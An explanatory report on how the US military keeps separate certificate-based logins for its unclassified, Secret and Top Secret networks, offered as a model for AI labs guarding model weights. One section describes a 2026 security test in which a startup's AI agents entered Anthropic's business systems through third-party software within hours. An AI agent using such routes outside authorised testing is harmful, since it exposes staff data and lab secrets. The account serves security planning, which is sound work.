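# Separate credential systems on classified government networks as a precedent for AI labs

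## What are SIPRNet and JWICS, and why do they have their own credentials?

The US Department of Defense (DoD) does its daily work on several separate computer networks. Unclassified email, personnel records and web browsing run over NIPRNet, the Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network. Information classified up to Secret runs over SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network. Top Secret information and intelligence held in restricted compartments run over JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System. An officer who works on all three networks has a separate login for each and may not insert a NIPRNet smart card into a SIPRNet computer.

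Similarly, most of what advanced AI companies keep on their computers is ordinary office material, but a small part, the weights of their best models, would be very valuable to a thief. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The government has long used separate logins for its most sensitive material and its office work, and it is an open question how much of that practice a private company could adopt.

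### The three networks

US classification rules grade information by the harm its release could do. Releasing Secret information could cause "serious damage" to national security, and releasing Top Secret information could cause "exceptionally grave damage". Some intelligence also requires specific approval for the compartment it belongs to, often because the material would reveal how an agency got it. A security clearance (the government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may have classified information) is not enough by itself to give someone access to a compartment.

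The Defense Information Systems Agency runs NIPRNet and SIPRNet, and the Defense Intelligence Agency runs JWICS. Nearly everyone who works for the Defense Department, including civilians and many contractors, uses NIPRNet. SIPRNet is used by those with a clearance whose work involves Secret material, such as operational planning, and by cleared staff elsewhere in government. According to DoD, the certificate system behind SIPRNet logins supports every federal agency that has users or systems on Secret networks. JWICS serves a narrower group, mainly intelligence analysts, military intelligence staffs and the officials who read their work.

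### How a certificate login works

Users of NIPRNet and SIPRNet log in with certificates, which rely on key pairs. A key pair is two large numbers that a computer generates together. The user keeps the private key, *sk*, secret and gives out the public key, *pk*. At each login, the user's device and the network agree on a piece of data, *r*, that has not been used before. The device computes a signature, *s* = Sign(*sk*, *r*), and the network runs Verify(*pk*, *r*, *s*), which succeeds only if the holder of *sk* made the signature. The device never sends the private key, and an eavesdropper who records *s* can't reuse it to log in because the next login uses a different *r*.

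This proves that someone holds a particular key, but not who they are. A certificate identifies the holder. It is a statement, signed by a certificate authority (CA), that binds a public key to a person, role or device. Before the CA signs, staff of a registration authority check the applicant's identity. CAs form a hierarchy under a root CA, and a computer that trusts the root will accept any certificate whose chain of signatures leads back to it. Together, the authorities, staff, software and rules are called a public key infrastructure (PKI). Anyone who gains control of a trusted CA can make a valid certificate in any name, so a network's choice of which roots to trust determines who could let an intruder in.

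On these networks, the private key is stored on a token, a smart card with a chip. The Air Force PKI System Program Office's *SIPRNet Hardware Token Frequently Asked Questions* (2011) explains that nobody can export the credentials from the chip, and that the user unlocks them with a PIN of 8 to 16 digits. The PIN is stored only on the chip, not in a database on the network, so there is no equivalent of the server password file that an intruder may be able to steal and use to log in as thousands of people.

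Cards get lost and people leave, so a CA must also be able to cancel a certificate before it expires. To do this, it publishes a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed list of the certificates that computers should no longer accept. Each certificate from the DoD PKI includes the address of the directory service that holds the list. A computer can download the entire list or, as DoD describes, query a responder about one certificate and receive "good", "revoked" or "unknown", which transfers much less data. Both methods require access to the revocation data, so a network with no outside connection needs its own copy of it. DoD runs the directory service on both NIPRNet and SIPRNet.

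### Networks, accounts and credentials

"Separate" can mean three different things in this setting, and a system may have one of them without the others.

Two networks are separate when no route carries traffic between them. A hacker on the internet who has learned a SIPRNet user's password still has no SIPRNet computer to type it into. But separation does not protect against someone who is already at a SIPRNet terminal.

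Two accounts are separate when the directory lists them as different users with different permissions, even if both belong to one person. For example, system administrators commonly have an ordinary account for email and a privileged one for changing other people's settings.

Two accounts have separate credentials when the credential that opens one does not open the other. Separate accounts can also share a credential. The Air Force newsletter *Network Access Made Easy and Secure with the New SIPRNet Hardware Token* (2011) describes an example on unclassified systems. At the time, Microsoft's directory software let a user's Common Access Card (CAC), the department's standard smart card for unclassified systems, log on to only one account within a group of linked networks. Administrators, help desk workers and medical staff with several accounts had to carry extra cards. The Air Force was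 about to let one CAC open several separate accounts, starting with one additional account, such as an administrator account, and later as many as its owner needed.

The Air Force expected to save money and labor on thousands of cards. It also claimed a security benefit, because losing an administrator's extra card could have serious consequences. Having fewer cards does reduce the number that can be lost, but a thief who has the remaining card and its PIN can now get into the administrator account as well as the email.

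None of this let people use the same card on different networks. SIPRNet needs its own cards, even though it has no ordinary route to NIPRNet, partly because a card is itself a small computer that people carry from one machine to another. If someone puts a CAC into a badly configured SIPRNet workstation, the Air Force PKI System Program Office requires an investigation into whether classified data got onto the card or malicious code got into the network.

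SIPRNet also accepts certificates from far fewer outside issuers than NIPRNet does. SIPRNet tokens, unlike CACs, carry certificates from CAs that the National Security Agency has approved for classified systems. On NIPRNet, DoD also accepts certificates from civilian agencies, approved commercial providers and some allies. On SIPRNet, it accepts outside certificates only from other federal agencies' CAs under the same national security root and from partner PKIs specifically approved for Secret networks. A break-in at a contractor's CA could therefore yield a certificate that works on NIPRNet but should not work on SIPRNet.

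The separate card seems less fundamental than the separate keys and issuers. In 2011 the department's long-term requirements already included a single card for both networks, but the Air Force PKI System Program Office explained that industry could not yet supply one "with appropriate separation" at an affordable price. So the planners were willing to put both sets of keys on one card, provided the chip kept them apart.

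### SIPRNet before tokens

SIPRNet, the Secret network, was separate well before it had smart-card logins. When the Air Force PKI System Program Office wrote its guide in March 2011, Air Force users still logged on to SIPRNet with a username and password, a weaker login than the smart cards already used on NIPRNet.

The guide lists several weaknesses of passwords. A password is a single factor, so anyone who learns it can use it. It can also cross the network as readable text, which an eavesdropper can capture. The rules meant to make passwords strong, such as complicated construction requirements and frequent changes, got in the way of people's work. The Air Force newsletter opened with a question about whether readers were tired of "complex usernames and passwords". These weaknesses are real and well known from other networks. But both documents come from the office that was promoting the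 token, and neither reports how often anyone had stolen or misused a SIPRNet password, so they don't show how much harm the weaknesses had done on SIPRNet.

Another weakness of passwords, which the guide leaves out, is that people can reuse them. If someone uses the same password on NIPRNet and SIPRNet, the credentials are no longer separate, and a SIPRNet server cannot detect the reuse. Tokens keep the credentials separate regardless of the user's habits.

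Tokens did not immediately replace passwords either. When the Air Force began a limited trial in March 2011, an account that accepted the token would normally still accept the old password, so a stolen password would still work. The Air Force PKI System Program Office described two ways to prevent this. Administrators could set the workstation to require a card, or they could use a setting that replaced the password with a 256-character string unknown to the user.

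### The same problem at an AI lab

Many companies log their staff in through single sign-on. One service, the identity provider, checks an employee's password and perhaps a security key, then issues a signed message that email, chat, payroll and other connected systems accept in place of their own logins. This is convenient, and it also helps security because the company can shut a departing employee out of every connected system in one step.

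Suppose a lab connects the systems that hold its model weights to the same identity provider as its email. An intruder who takes over the provider, or an administrator account on it, can then produce a valid sign-in message for any employee, and both the email and weight systems will accept it. The login would do nothing to stop the intruder, though other defenses might, such as a network with no route from the office network or a rule that two people must approve any copying of weights.

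How much this matters depends on who is trying to get in. The usual yardstick comes from RAND, a US research institute, where Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024. They defined five security levels by the kind of attacker that a lab at each level could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who take opportunities as they find them and put limited effort into any one target.
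- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: standard operations by the most capable states.
- SL5: top-priority operations by those same states.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a later attempt to turn the top level into concrete requirements, describes such attackers as having state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. No lab has published a score on this scale. In *Security*, a talk on data center security, Lisa Thiergart's personal guess was that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. Thiergart helps lead the SL5 Task Force, which campaigns for the highest level and also states on its page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that current best practice at the labs falls short of SL5.

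A recent case shows how quickly an outsider can get into a lab's office systems. On October 26, 2026, the *Washington Post* reported that Cathedral, a security startup a few months old, had entered internal systems at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes how Cathedral's AI agents got in through third-party software for administration, sales, personnel and IT. They were working under a program that lets outsiders test Anthropic's security. Cathedral says this took less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models.

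Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as limited. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the fullest version of its reply in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic said Cathedral had reached parts of the sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic user account records, but not customers' conversations with Claude, the code of Anthropic's AI systems or the model weights. It added that Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

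In its draft report, Cathedral treats the episode as a wake-up call for the country, arguing that flaws in ordinary business software are enough to endanger the most advanced organizations. Anthropic replies that Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications, broke some of the testing program's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. The press accounts do not identify the rules, though Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* does exclude systems that outside providers own or run. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Cathedral sells security tools to companies and government agencies and Anthropic's business depends on trust in its models. The most useful outside opinion is probably that of Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the report at the *Post*'s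 invitation. According to 凤凰网, Stamos thought that the researchers had found a significant problem, that outside applications connected to company systems cause difficulties everywhere, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

The public record doesn't show that separation protected the weights, even though the office systems were compromised and the weights were not. Neither company has described how logins to Anthropic's business systems relate to logins for the systems that hold weights, and the press has not reported whether Cathedral's agents tried to get from one to the other. The case does show that a small team with AI agents could get into a leading lab's business systems within a day, through software the lab did not write.

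The Slack messages raise a further difficulty. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that the know-how behind a model, unlike its weights, is spread across source code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and that a colleague can pass some of it on in a brief exchange. SIPRNet separates conversations as well as files by giving its users separate email accounts on the Secret network, and they use their tokens to sign and encrypt that email. If a lab put only its weights behind a second login, its staff would still be using the office chat system to discuss how the weights were made.

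## How are the separate credential systems built?

The US government runs three main certificate hierarchies, for unclassified, Secret and Top Secret systems. Different bodies set the rules for each, and a certificate from one level does not normally give access to accounts at another.

The Secret hierarchy came last. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), a group of federal agencies that sets security rules for classified and other sensitive government systems, ordered it in March 2009. By then the civilian government had a common authority for unclassified certificates and the intelligence agencies managed their own, but at the Secret level DoD and the FBI had each built a separate system. CNSS's *National Policy for Public Key Infrastructure in National Security Systems* (2009) required both to move to a shared one, the National Security Systems PKI (NSS PKI). The detailed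 rulebook, CNSS's *Instruction for National Security Systems Public Key Infrastructure X.509 Certificate Policy*, states its purpose as closing the gap between the other two hierarchies.

| | Unclassified | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main network | NIPRNet | SIPRNet | JWICS |
| Hierarchy | Federal PKI; DoD unclassified PKI | NSS PKI | Intelligence Community PKI |
| Who sets the rules | Federal PKI Policy Authority; DoD's chief information officer | CNSS, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Director of National Intelligence |
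| Who runs the root CA | NSA, for DoD's root | NSA | Not given in the CNSS and DoD rules |
| Usual credential | CAC at DoD, PIV card at civilian agencies | SIPRNet token | Not given in the CNSS and DoD rules |

The unclassified level has two certificate policies because DoD runs its own hierarchy alongside the civilian one. Their owners revise them separately. The Federal PKI Policy Authority's *X.509 Certificate Policy for the U.S. Federal PKI Common Policy Framework* (2025) reached version 2.10 in February 2025, and DoD's *X.509 Certificate Policy* (2025) reached version 11 that December.

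The unclassified and Secret hierarchies have different keys and rules, but they share operators. According to DoD's *Public Key Infrastructure and Public Key Enabling* (2023), the NSA runs the root CAs for both, the Defense Information Systems Agency runs issuing CAs in both, and a single program office manages DoD's part of both. Stealing a signing key from one hierarchy would not give a thief a key from the other, but a flaw in how the NSA protects its roots could affect both.

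DoD also has a separate hierarchy, the US Coalition PKI, for networks it shares with allies. The Air Force runs the root of this hierarchy, and certificates from the hierarchy must not be used to access accounts on NIPRNet or SIPRNet. So DoD separates credentials by who shares a network as well as by classification.

The CNSS rulebook described here is version 1.3.3, from October 2014. Some of the numbers may have changed since then. DoD's 2023 instruction cites the rulebook under a slightly different title, which suggests a later revision, and also cites a 2017 edition of the CNSS policy. The *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart*, from the DoD-sponsored information center CSIAC, lists no new edition of either document between January 2024 and April 2026.

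### From the root to the user

The NSA runs the root CA of the NSS PKI on behalf of CNSS. The NSA director has the final say on the rules, which CAs may join, and which outside PKIs to trust, after a governing body of the participating agencies has reviewed each proposal.

The root signs certificates for lower CAs, its own equipment and operators, and approved outside CAs, but not for ordinary users. An intermediate CA may sit below the root. It can also sign certificates for other CAs but not for ordinary users. Subordinate CAs issue the certificates that people and devices use.

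This arrangement keeps the root key, the most valuable one, out of daily use. A root certificate can last 25 years, and the root needs to sign a new CA certificate only occasionally. A subordinate CA's key is used every day, so it is more exposed, and CNSS limits the CA's certificate to 10 years. If someone steals that key, the CA above can revoke that CA's certificate, and the rest of the hierarchy keeps working.

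CNSS also limits the names that each CA may use. When one CA authorizes another, it must restrict the new CA to a set of names no wider than its own. Someone who steals the key of one agency's CA should then be unable to make a certificate for another agency's staff. How well this works depends on the software that checks certificates, and CNSS requires technical enforcement of the limits only "where feasible".

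An agency can run its own subordinate certificate authority or use a shared one. CNSS's *National Directive to Implement Public Key Infrastructure for the Protection of Systems* (2012) gave the Defense Information Systems Agency the job of running the shared service, which charges agencies for certificates and tokens. DoD explains that CNSS did not think it cost-effective for every agency to build its own PKI. The service began issuing tokens in June 2013.

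The 2012 directive gives two purposes for the NSS PKI: helping agencies share information securely and providing strong logins. It does not list keeping unclassified credentials out as a purpose. DoD accepts suitable NSS PKI credentials from any federal agency, so one token can work on several agencies' Secret systems if its owner has an account on each. In effect, CNSS kept the Secret level firmly separate while making it easier to move between agencies within it. This is convenient for analysts, but a thief with a token and its PIN may be able to use them in more places.

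The single hierarchy has exceptions. An agency may ask to run a local PKI on a closed Secret network if it can show a compelling need. Some DoD organizations also have local CAs for their own devices. These CAs may not issue certificates to people, and their certificates must stay within the organization's network.

### Certificate types and policy identifiers

The NSS PKI issues six types of certificate. People use identity certificates to log in, signature certificates to sign documents and email, and encryption certificates to receive encrypted messages. Code-signing certificates authenticate software, content-signing certificates authenticate other data, and system or device certificates identify machines such as web servers and routers.

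A certificate can also name a role, such as a duty officer, instead of a person. CNSS requires a named individual to take responsibility for the key, and the agency must always be able to tell who was using it. DoD allows certificates for AI programs and other software that acts on someone's behalf, but each program must have its own authorization for what it does. This may matter to AI labs, where software agents may also need access to sensitive systems.

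Every certificate except the root's own contains at least one policy identifier, a number that shows which rules the CA followed. For example, 2.16.840.1.101.3.2.1.21.2 marks a certificate whose private key is in approved hardware. If the last digit is 1, the key may be in software. The CA's signature covers the identifier, so changing it invalidates the signature.

Users may not copy a key held under the hardware policy, and identity certificates under it last up to three years. Under the software policy, users may back up their own keys on removable media, and identity certificates normally last one year. A server that protects especially sensitive files could accept the hardware policy's identifier and reject the software policy's.

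CNSS allows its standard certificates to protect only information classified Secret or below, and only within Secret networks. The policy identifier in a certificate cannot enforce these limits by itself. A certificate authority can mark a field as "critical", which requires software to reject the certificate if it cannot process that field. CNSS does not require this mark on the policy field, but warns that anyone who ignores the field does so "at their own risk". Enforcement therefore depends partly on administrators configuring their servers to check the field.

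### Protecting the keys

Because a stolen CA key would let a thief create working credentials, CNSS protects these keys more strictly than users' keys. No one person may activate a CA's signing key or access hardware that contains the whole key. Two people must be present to reach the CA's equipment, and a control such as a door with two locks must enforce this. Staff keep PINs and other activation data away from the hardware that data unlocks. If nobody is on site for more than 24 hours, the building needs an intrusion alarm, and someone must check it at least once a day. Independent auditors examine each CA before it opens and normally at least every three years.

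These rules make it much harder for one insider to steal a CA key. They would not stop two insiders working together, or someone tricking the CA into signing a certificate for the wrong person.

The NSA must approve cryptographic hardware specifically for use with the NSS PKI on a Secret network. This covers users' tokens and the modules that hold CA keys. Software can instead pass the lowest level of FIPS 140, the government's standard test for cryptographic products.

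CNSS treats encryption keys differently from the keys used for logging in and signing. If a user loses the only copy of an encryption key, nobody can read the messages that others encrypted for that user. The CA therefore puts a copy of each encryption key in escrow, a protected store, before it issues the certificate, and keeps it for at least a year after the certificate expires. The user can request the key, and so can managers, law enforcement officers, counterintelligence agents and federal courts. When the request comes from someone other than the user, two people in trusted roles must control the recovery, but nobody is required to tell the user.

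CNSS forbids escrow of identity and signature keys because anyone with a copy could log in as the user or sign in the user's name. Losing one of these keys is also less serious than losing an encryption key, since the user can get a new one without losing access to old messages. The ban is workable only because users have a separate key for encryption. A thief who copied the escrowed keys could read a great deal of encrypted mail but could not use them to log in as the users.

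For example, DoD's rules allow special tokens for the staff of generals and senior officials. A staff member's token can contain a copy of the general's encryption key, so the staff member can read encrypted mail sent to the general. The token also has a separate signing certificate that identifies the staff member, who may never sign as the general.

### No waivers

CNSS does not allow waivers from the certificate rules. If an agency's practice doesn't fit them, an existing policy identifier must cover it, the agency must ask for a policy change, or CNSS must create a new identifier for it.

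These rules have some flexibility, because an exception can become an official category. One policy identifier is for devices that can identify themselves to the CA only with a name and password. Others are for outside CAs that do not meet all of the CNSS requirements. These categories may well have started as requests for exceptions. With approval, people deployed in difficult conditions can also have software certificates that last up to three years.

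A new identifier still has an advantage over a private waiver because it appears in every certificate that relies on the weaker practice, so a server can refuse those certificates. The server could not check for a waiver that existed only in a manager's files.

### A SIPRNet login, step by step

DoD describes the main checks that any system must make before it accepts a certificate. Combined with the CNSS rules for tokens, these checks give the following sequence when an analyst logs in to SIPRNet, though the software may do some steps in a different order.

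The analyst's certificate is *C*ᵤ, and the subordinate CA that issued it has certificate *C*ₛ. The analyst, the subordinate CA and the root have public keys *pk*ᵤ, *pk*ₛ and *pk*ᵣ.

1. The analyst inserts the token and enters the PIN. The chip checks the PIN and unlocks the private key, *sk*ᵤ.
2. The workstation reads *C*ᵤ from the token and sends it to the login server.
3. The server uses *pk*ₛ to check the subordinate CA's signature on *C*ᵤ, and then *pk*ᵣ to check the root's signature on *C*ₛ. If there is an intermediate CA, the server makes one more check of the same kind. It then looks for the root in its trust store, the list of CAs that its administrators have told it to accept.
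4. The server checks that the certificates are in date and that no CA has revoked them. It may also check the policy identifier.
5. The chip signs a fresh piece of data, *r*, with *sk*ᵤ, and the server verifies the signature with *pk*ᵤ.
6. The server finds the account that belongs to the name in the certificate. DoD systems often use a field based on the person's ten-digit DoD identification number.
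7. The server opens the account and applies its permissions.

Certificates are not secret, so without step 5 anyone with a copy of one could log in. Step 6 matters because, as DoD points out, a valid certificate that matches no account shows only that someone has a valid certificate. The system would have no basis for deciding what that person may see.

DoD's 2023 instruction requires a separate token for administrator accounts on unclassified networks. In 2011 the Air Force had planned to let one CAC open both an ordinary account and an administrator account. People who control an entire group of linked computers need yet another token for the account they use to do so, a rule DoD traces to a 2014 Cyber Command order about the theft of Windows credentials. On SIPRNet, administrators' tokens hold only a login certificate, with none for signing or encrypting email.

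### Why a Common Access Card does not work there

Suppose the analyst breaks the rules and uses a CAC instead. The first two steps might still work, since the CAC is also a smart card with a PIN and certificates. But the login fails at step 3, because the CAC's certificate leads back to DoD's unclassified root, which a properly configured SIPRNet server does not have in its trust store. If the login reached step 5, the CAC could pass it, because its chip can sign *r* and its public key will verify the signature.

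Nobody can put an NSS PKI CA's valid signature on the CAC's certificate without that CA's private key, or sign *r* as the owner of a SIPRNet token without the private key on that token. Both protections rely on published mathematical algorithms of the kind that ordinary websites use. CNSS requires at least 112 bits of security, meaning the best known attack should take roughly 2¹¹² operations. A large enough quantum computer could break these algorithms. CSIAC notes that a CNSS policy of March 2025 is meant to move national security systems toward algorithms that resist such attacks.

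The CAC fails step 3 only because its chain of signatures, though valid, ends at a root that the SIPRNet server does not trust. If an administrator added DoD's unclassified root to the server's trust store, the same calculations would accept the CAC. Step 6 might still stop the login, depending on how the SIPRNet directory records its users' names. But this would be a weak barrier, because DoD designed the usual name fields to stay the same when a person gets a new credential.

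Trust stores also change fairly often. DoD adds new CAs to its unclassified PKI about once a year and warns that system owners who do not update their trust stores may lock out users with new cards. It provides a tool that installs the certificates. Administrators therefore have a regular, legitimate reason to change their trust stores, and they may make mistakes when they do.

Policy specifies what administrators should put on the list. CNSS requires Secret systems to get their certificates from the NSS PKI, and DoD applies this requirement to contractors even when they connect to SIPRNet from their own buildings. Auditors can check compliance with these rules, but the rules cannot physically stop an administrator from installing the wrong root.

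An AI lab could have the same problem. Suppose it set up a separate CA for its weight enclave, the isolated part of its network where it stores and uses model weights. If an engineer added the office CA to the enclave's trust store to fix a login fault, office credentials could pass the certificate check there, even though the enclave's own CA would still be secure.

The CNSS rules do allow one form of mathematical separation, for encryption. Two people can agree on a secret key by starting from a shared point *G* on an elliptic curve. One has a private number *a* and publishes *aG*, the other has *b* and publishes *bG*, and both can then compute *abG*. CNSS lets a closed community use a different starting point, *G*′. If an outsider who uses *G* tries to exchange keys with a member who uses *G*′, the outsider computes *abG*′ and the member computes *abG*, so their keys differ. Using a separate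 starting point is optional and does not affect logins.

### JWICS

JWICS, the Top Secret network, is outside almost all of these rules. CNSS's 2009 policy excludes systems that process Top Secret information. DoD's 2023 instruction excludes systems that process compartmented intelligence, which come under the Director of National Intelligence. The CNSS instruction names that director's office as the manager of the Intelligence Community PKI and states that it does not change the director's authority.

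This implies that work is divided differently on JWICS than on SIPRNet. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs JWICS, while another body manages the certificates for that level. DoD requires its own PKI program office to coordinate with an "intelligence community PKI manager" so that DoD's certificates and systems can support joint operations.

CNSS and DoD give little other detail. They don't say who runs the root of the Intelligence Community PKI, what CAs are below it, or whether JWICS users carry a smart card, keep their keys in software or log in some other way. The intelligence agencies may well use two-person control and key escrow, as CNSS does, but the Secret-level rules are not evidence that they do. The published detail available to AI labs as a precedent is therefore mostly about SIPRNet, which protects less sensitive information than JWICS.

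DoD makes a similar exception for special access programs, which are defense projects with extra restrictions on who may know about them. Because these programs are so sensitive, DoD requires their managers to run the programs' systems independently, under a separate chief information officer. So the department's standard credential rules don't cover its most sensitive systems, and the people responsible for those systems set their own rules.

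## How does a person get, renew and lose a SIPRNet credential?

Getting a SIPRNet credential takes an in-person visit, four checks and a signed receipt. The rules for revoking one are longer because they cover lost tokens, lapsed clearances and dishonest or careless staff. Both sets of rules come from the 2014 CNSS rulebook. The Department of the Air Force's *Identity, Credential and Access Management (ICAM)* (2021) still requires the service's chief information security officer to follow that rulebook.

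Suppose an Air Force planner has just moved to a job that involves Secret material and needs a token.

### The four checks

The planner has to appear before an RA officer or a trusted agent. An RA officer works for the registration authority (RA) and can approve certificates. A trusted agent checks applicants on an RA officer's behalf, often at a distant site, but cannot approve certificates. Whoever meets the planner has to establish four things:

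1. Identity. The planner shows two original documents from the list that US employers use for new hires, including at least one government photo ID, or a PIV card from the unclassified side. The officer or agent inspects them for signs of forgery and also checks them electronically if the issuer offers that service.
2. Citizenship. This comes from an official source, such as a security database, or from a document such as a passport or birth certificate.
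3. Clearance. An official source must show that the planner has a current clearance of at least Secret.
4. Account. The planner must already have an account on an approved US Secret-level system.

The officer or agent then signs a declaration that they made these checks.

The RA confirms that the person at the desk is the planner who was approved to see Secret material. Security officials gave that approval when they granted the clearance, and the people who run the Secret system gave it again when they opened the account. An impostor with good forged papers would therefore have to impersonate someone who already had both a clearance and an account.

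A person must have an account before receiving the credential that opens it, but can apply for both together. AFRICOM's *Account Creation Process* has new users of US Africa Command's networks submit an access request, a user agreement, a training certificate and the token form, DD Form 2842. People who already have a SIPRNet token skip the token form, because the same token can open the new account.

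### From approval to a working token

CNSS requires the planner to sign an acknowledgement of the duties that come with the certificate, such as protecting the private key and reporting its loss, before using the key. The CA must also issue the certificate within 30 days of the in-person check. If the CA misses that deadline, the RA or trusted agent has to confirm the planner's identity again.

The token's chip can generate the key pair. If another approved device generates it, nobody may keep a copy of the private key after loading it onto the token, except for the escrowed copy of the encryption key. Applicants who generate their own keys must prove that they hold the private key. Otherwise, an applicant could submit a colleague's public key and get a certificate that attached the applicant's name to the colleague's signatures.

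In 2011, most Air Force users got their tokens from a local registration authority (LRA), who did the RA's work at one base. According to the Air Force PKI System Program Office, the LRA met the user in person, looked up the user's record in a secure version of DoD's personnel database and handed over a token with a one-time password. The user then finished enrolling at a kiosk and chose a PIN there, so the LRA didn't need to know it. The Kaiserslautern American's *Network access made easy, secure with new SIPRNet hardware token* reported that Ramstein Air Base in Germany could issue about 70 tokens a day.

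The process was slower for users at small, remote sites and could take 10 business days or more. A trusted agent checked the user's identity and sent a request to an LRA. The LRA shipped the token to the agent and sent the agent the initial PIN by encrypted email. The agent gave both to the user, who had to change the PIN.

This left one person holding someone else's token and PIN, which the 2014 edition of the CNSS rules forbids. A trusted agent may never have both the private key and its PIN for another person's certificate. The PIN must also travel at a different time and by a different route from the token.

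The user must also confirm that the token arrived. Nobody may activate it before then, and the CA or RA must revoke the certificates if the confirmation does not come in time. This protects against a token going missing in the mail, but less well against a dishonest agent, who might forge the confirmation too.

### Who may do what

CNSS uses the term "trusted roles" for jobs in which a person could damage the whole system. People in these roles must be US citizens with at least a Secret clearance and no felony conviction. CA staff and auditors also need a deeper background investigation.

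| Role | Main work | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| CA staff | Run the CA, back up its keys, publish CRLs, approve RA officers' certificates | May not act as RA officers for ordinary users |
| RA officers | Check applicants, approve and revoke users' certificates, handle requests for escrowed keys | May not belong to the CA staff |
| Trusted agents | Check applicants and their documents | May not approve certificates, revocations or key recovery |
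| Security auditors | Review the logs of CAs and RAs | May not hold any other trusted role |

CA staff control the machine that signs certificates, while RA officers control whose names go into them. Someone who did both jobs could issue a certificate to an invented user and, if they were also the auditor, remove the evidence. CNSS says it divides these jobs among different people so that "any malicious activity requires collusion".

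CA staff may do an RA officer's work only when they issue certificates to other CAs or to RA officers. This is the one exception to the split between the two roles, made because someone has to appoint the first RA officers. A new RA officer must prove their identity to a member of the CA staff, another RA officer or two trusted agents.

The two-person rule for CA keys and escrowed keys also covers maintaining the CA's equipment and archiving or deleting its audit logs. For the logs, one of the two people must be a security auditor, so an administrator who has misused the CA cannot erase the record alone.

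The two-person rule does not cover issuing a certificate to an ordinary user. A single RA officer may inspect the planner's documents and approve the certificate. The rules therefore do not quite achieve their stated aim, because one corrupt officer could approve a certificate for someone who had failed the checks or did not exist.

That certificate would still need a matching account before it gave access to anything, and the logs would record the approval. But an auditor who reviews the logs by hand only has to do so once a month and may read as little as 33 percent of the entries. If the auditor picked that third at random, a false approval would have about a two-in-three chance of being missed. CNSS also allows an alternative to manual review, in which software examines every entry and alerts the auditors.

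The Air Force PKI System Program Office's *Air Force Registration Authority Restructures the DAF LRA Program* sets out a plan, starting in March 2026, for most bases to rely on trusted agents instead of their own local registration authorities (LRAs). Agents can do about 90 percent of an LRA's job after one or two hours of training, but only a central team of registration authorities can start a certificate request for a SIPRNet token.

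The office presents the change as a way to improve oversight after poor audit results. The change may also make it harder to get a false token. At a base with only trusted agents, one person meets the applicant and another creates the request, so a false token would require two dishonest people or one who could deceive the other.

### A second credential for the staff

An RA officer also needs SIPRNet for ordinary work, such as reading email. CNSS requires RA officers and CA staff to log in to their trusted roles with a credential "distinct from any credential" they use for anything else.

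An RA officer also has a dedicated account on the RA's equipment and may not use it on any other workstation or for any other task. If the computer has other uses, the RA's software must run from a removable hard drive or similar device, and staff must turn the power off completely between uses because a restart could leave data in memory.

The rules do not give a reason for the second credential, but an obvious one is to limit the damage from malicious software, which an officer can pick up by reading email and opening documents. Such software cannot copy the private key off a token, but it may be able to make the chip sign things while the token is unlocked in the reader. If the officer used one credential for everything, an infected email could lead to false certificates for any number of people. With two credentials, an intruder who got into the officer's email would still have to break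 into the RA's equipment.

Both of the officer's credentials are for the same Secret network, so CNSS separates credentials by how much damage their holder could do as well as by the network's classification. Separation by potential damage is closer to an AI lab's situation than the split between NIPRNet and SIPRNet, because a lab has no classification levels but does have a few employees who can grant access to everyone else.

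The rule covers CA staff and RA officers but not trusted agents or security auditors. Staff who are physically at the equipment can log in with just a strong password, but those connecting remotely need a certificate.

### Renewal and forgotten PINs

CNSS distinguishes between renewing a certificate, which keeps the same key pair, and re-keying it, which creates a new pair. The key and the identity certificate on the token are both limited to three years, so a planner whose certificate has run its full term needs a re-key.

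The planner can request a new certificate electronically by signing the request with the current one, if the current one has not expired and no CA has revoked it. The new certificate must expire no more than six years after the last in-person check. For example, if staff check the planner on June 1, 2027, and issue a certificate that day, it can run until June 1, 2030. The planner can then re-key online for a second certificate that runs until June 1, 2033. After that, the planner has to appear in person again.

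DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported in its fiscal year 2016 review that a surge of certificates was reaching the three-year limit. Holders had to go through an RA to renew them, which the office described as time-consuming.

An online re-key does not require a new check of the planner's clearance. CNSS allows a valid identity certificate to serve as proof of clearance when someone requests a new signature or encryption certificate. This is safe only if someone revokes the identity certificate as soon as the clearance lapses. If nobody tells the RA that a person has lost their clearance, that person could keep a valid certificate until their next in-person check, up to six years after the last one.

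PINs don't expire. The Air Force PKI System Program Office says users who know their PIN can change it at their own workstation, but five wrong entries in a row lock the token. An eight-digit PIN, the shortest allowed, has 10⁸ possible values, so a thief has a one in 20 million chance of guessing a random one in five tries. The chance is higher if the user chose something guessable, such as a date.

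A user with a locked token has to go to an RA, an LRA or a trusted agent to have the PIN reset. When testers tried new releases of the token management system in July and August 2016, DOT&E found that the software gave trusted agents too many privileges. An agent who meant to reset a PIN could renew a certificate by mistake, even though the rules barred trusted agents from approving certificates.

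### Misplaced and lost tokens

Suppose the planner can't find the token but is fairly sure it is in a locked office. If the CA revoked the certificates, the planner would have to enroll again, perhaps unnecessarily. CNSS lets CAs offer suspension for such cases. The CA puts the certificates on the CRL while someone looks for the token, and takes them off if it turns up safe.

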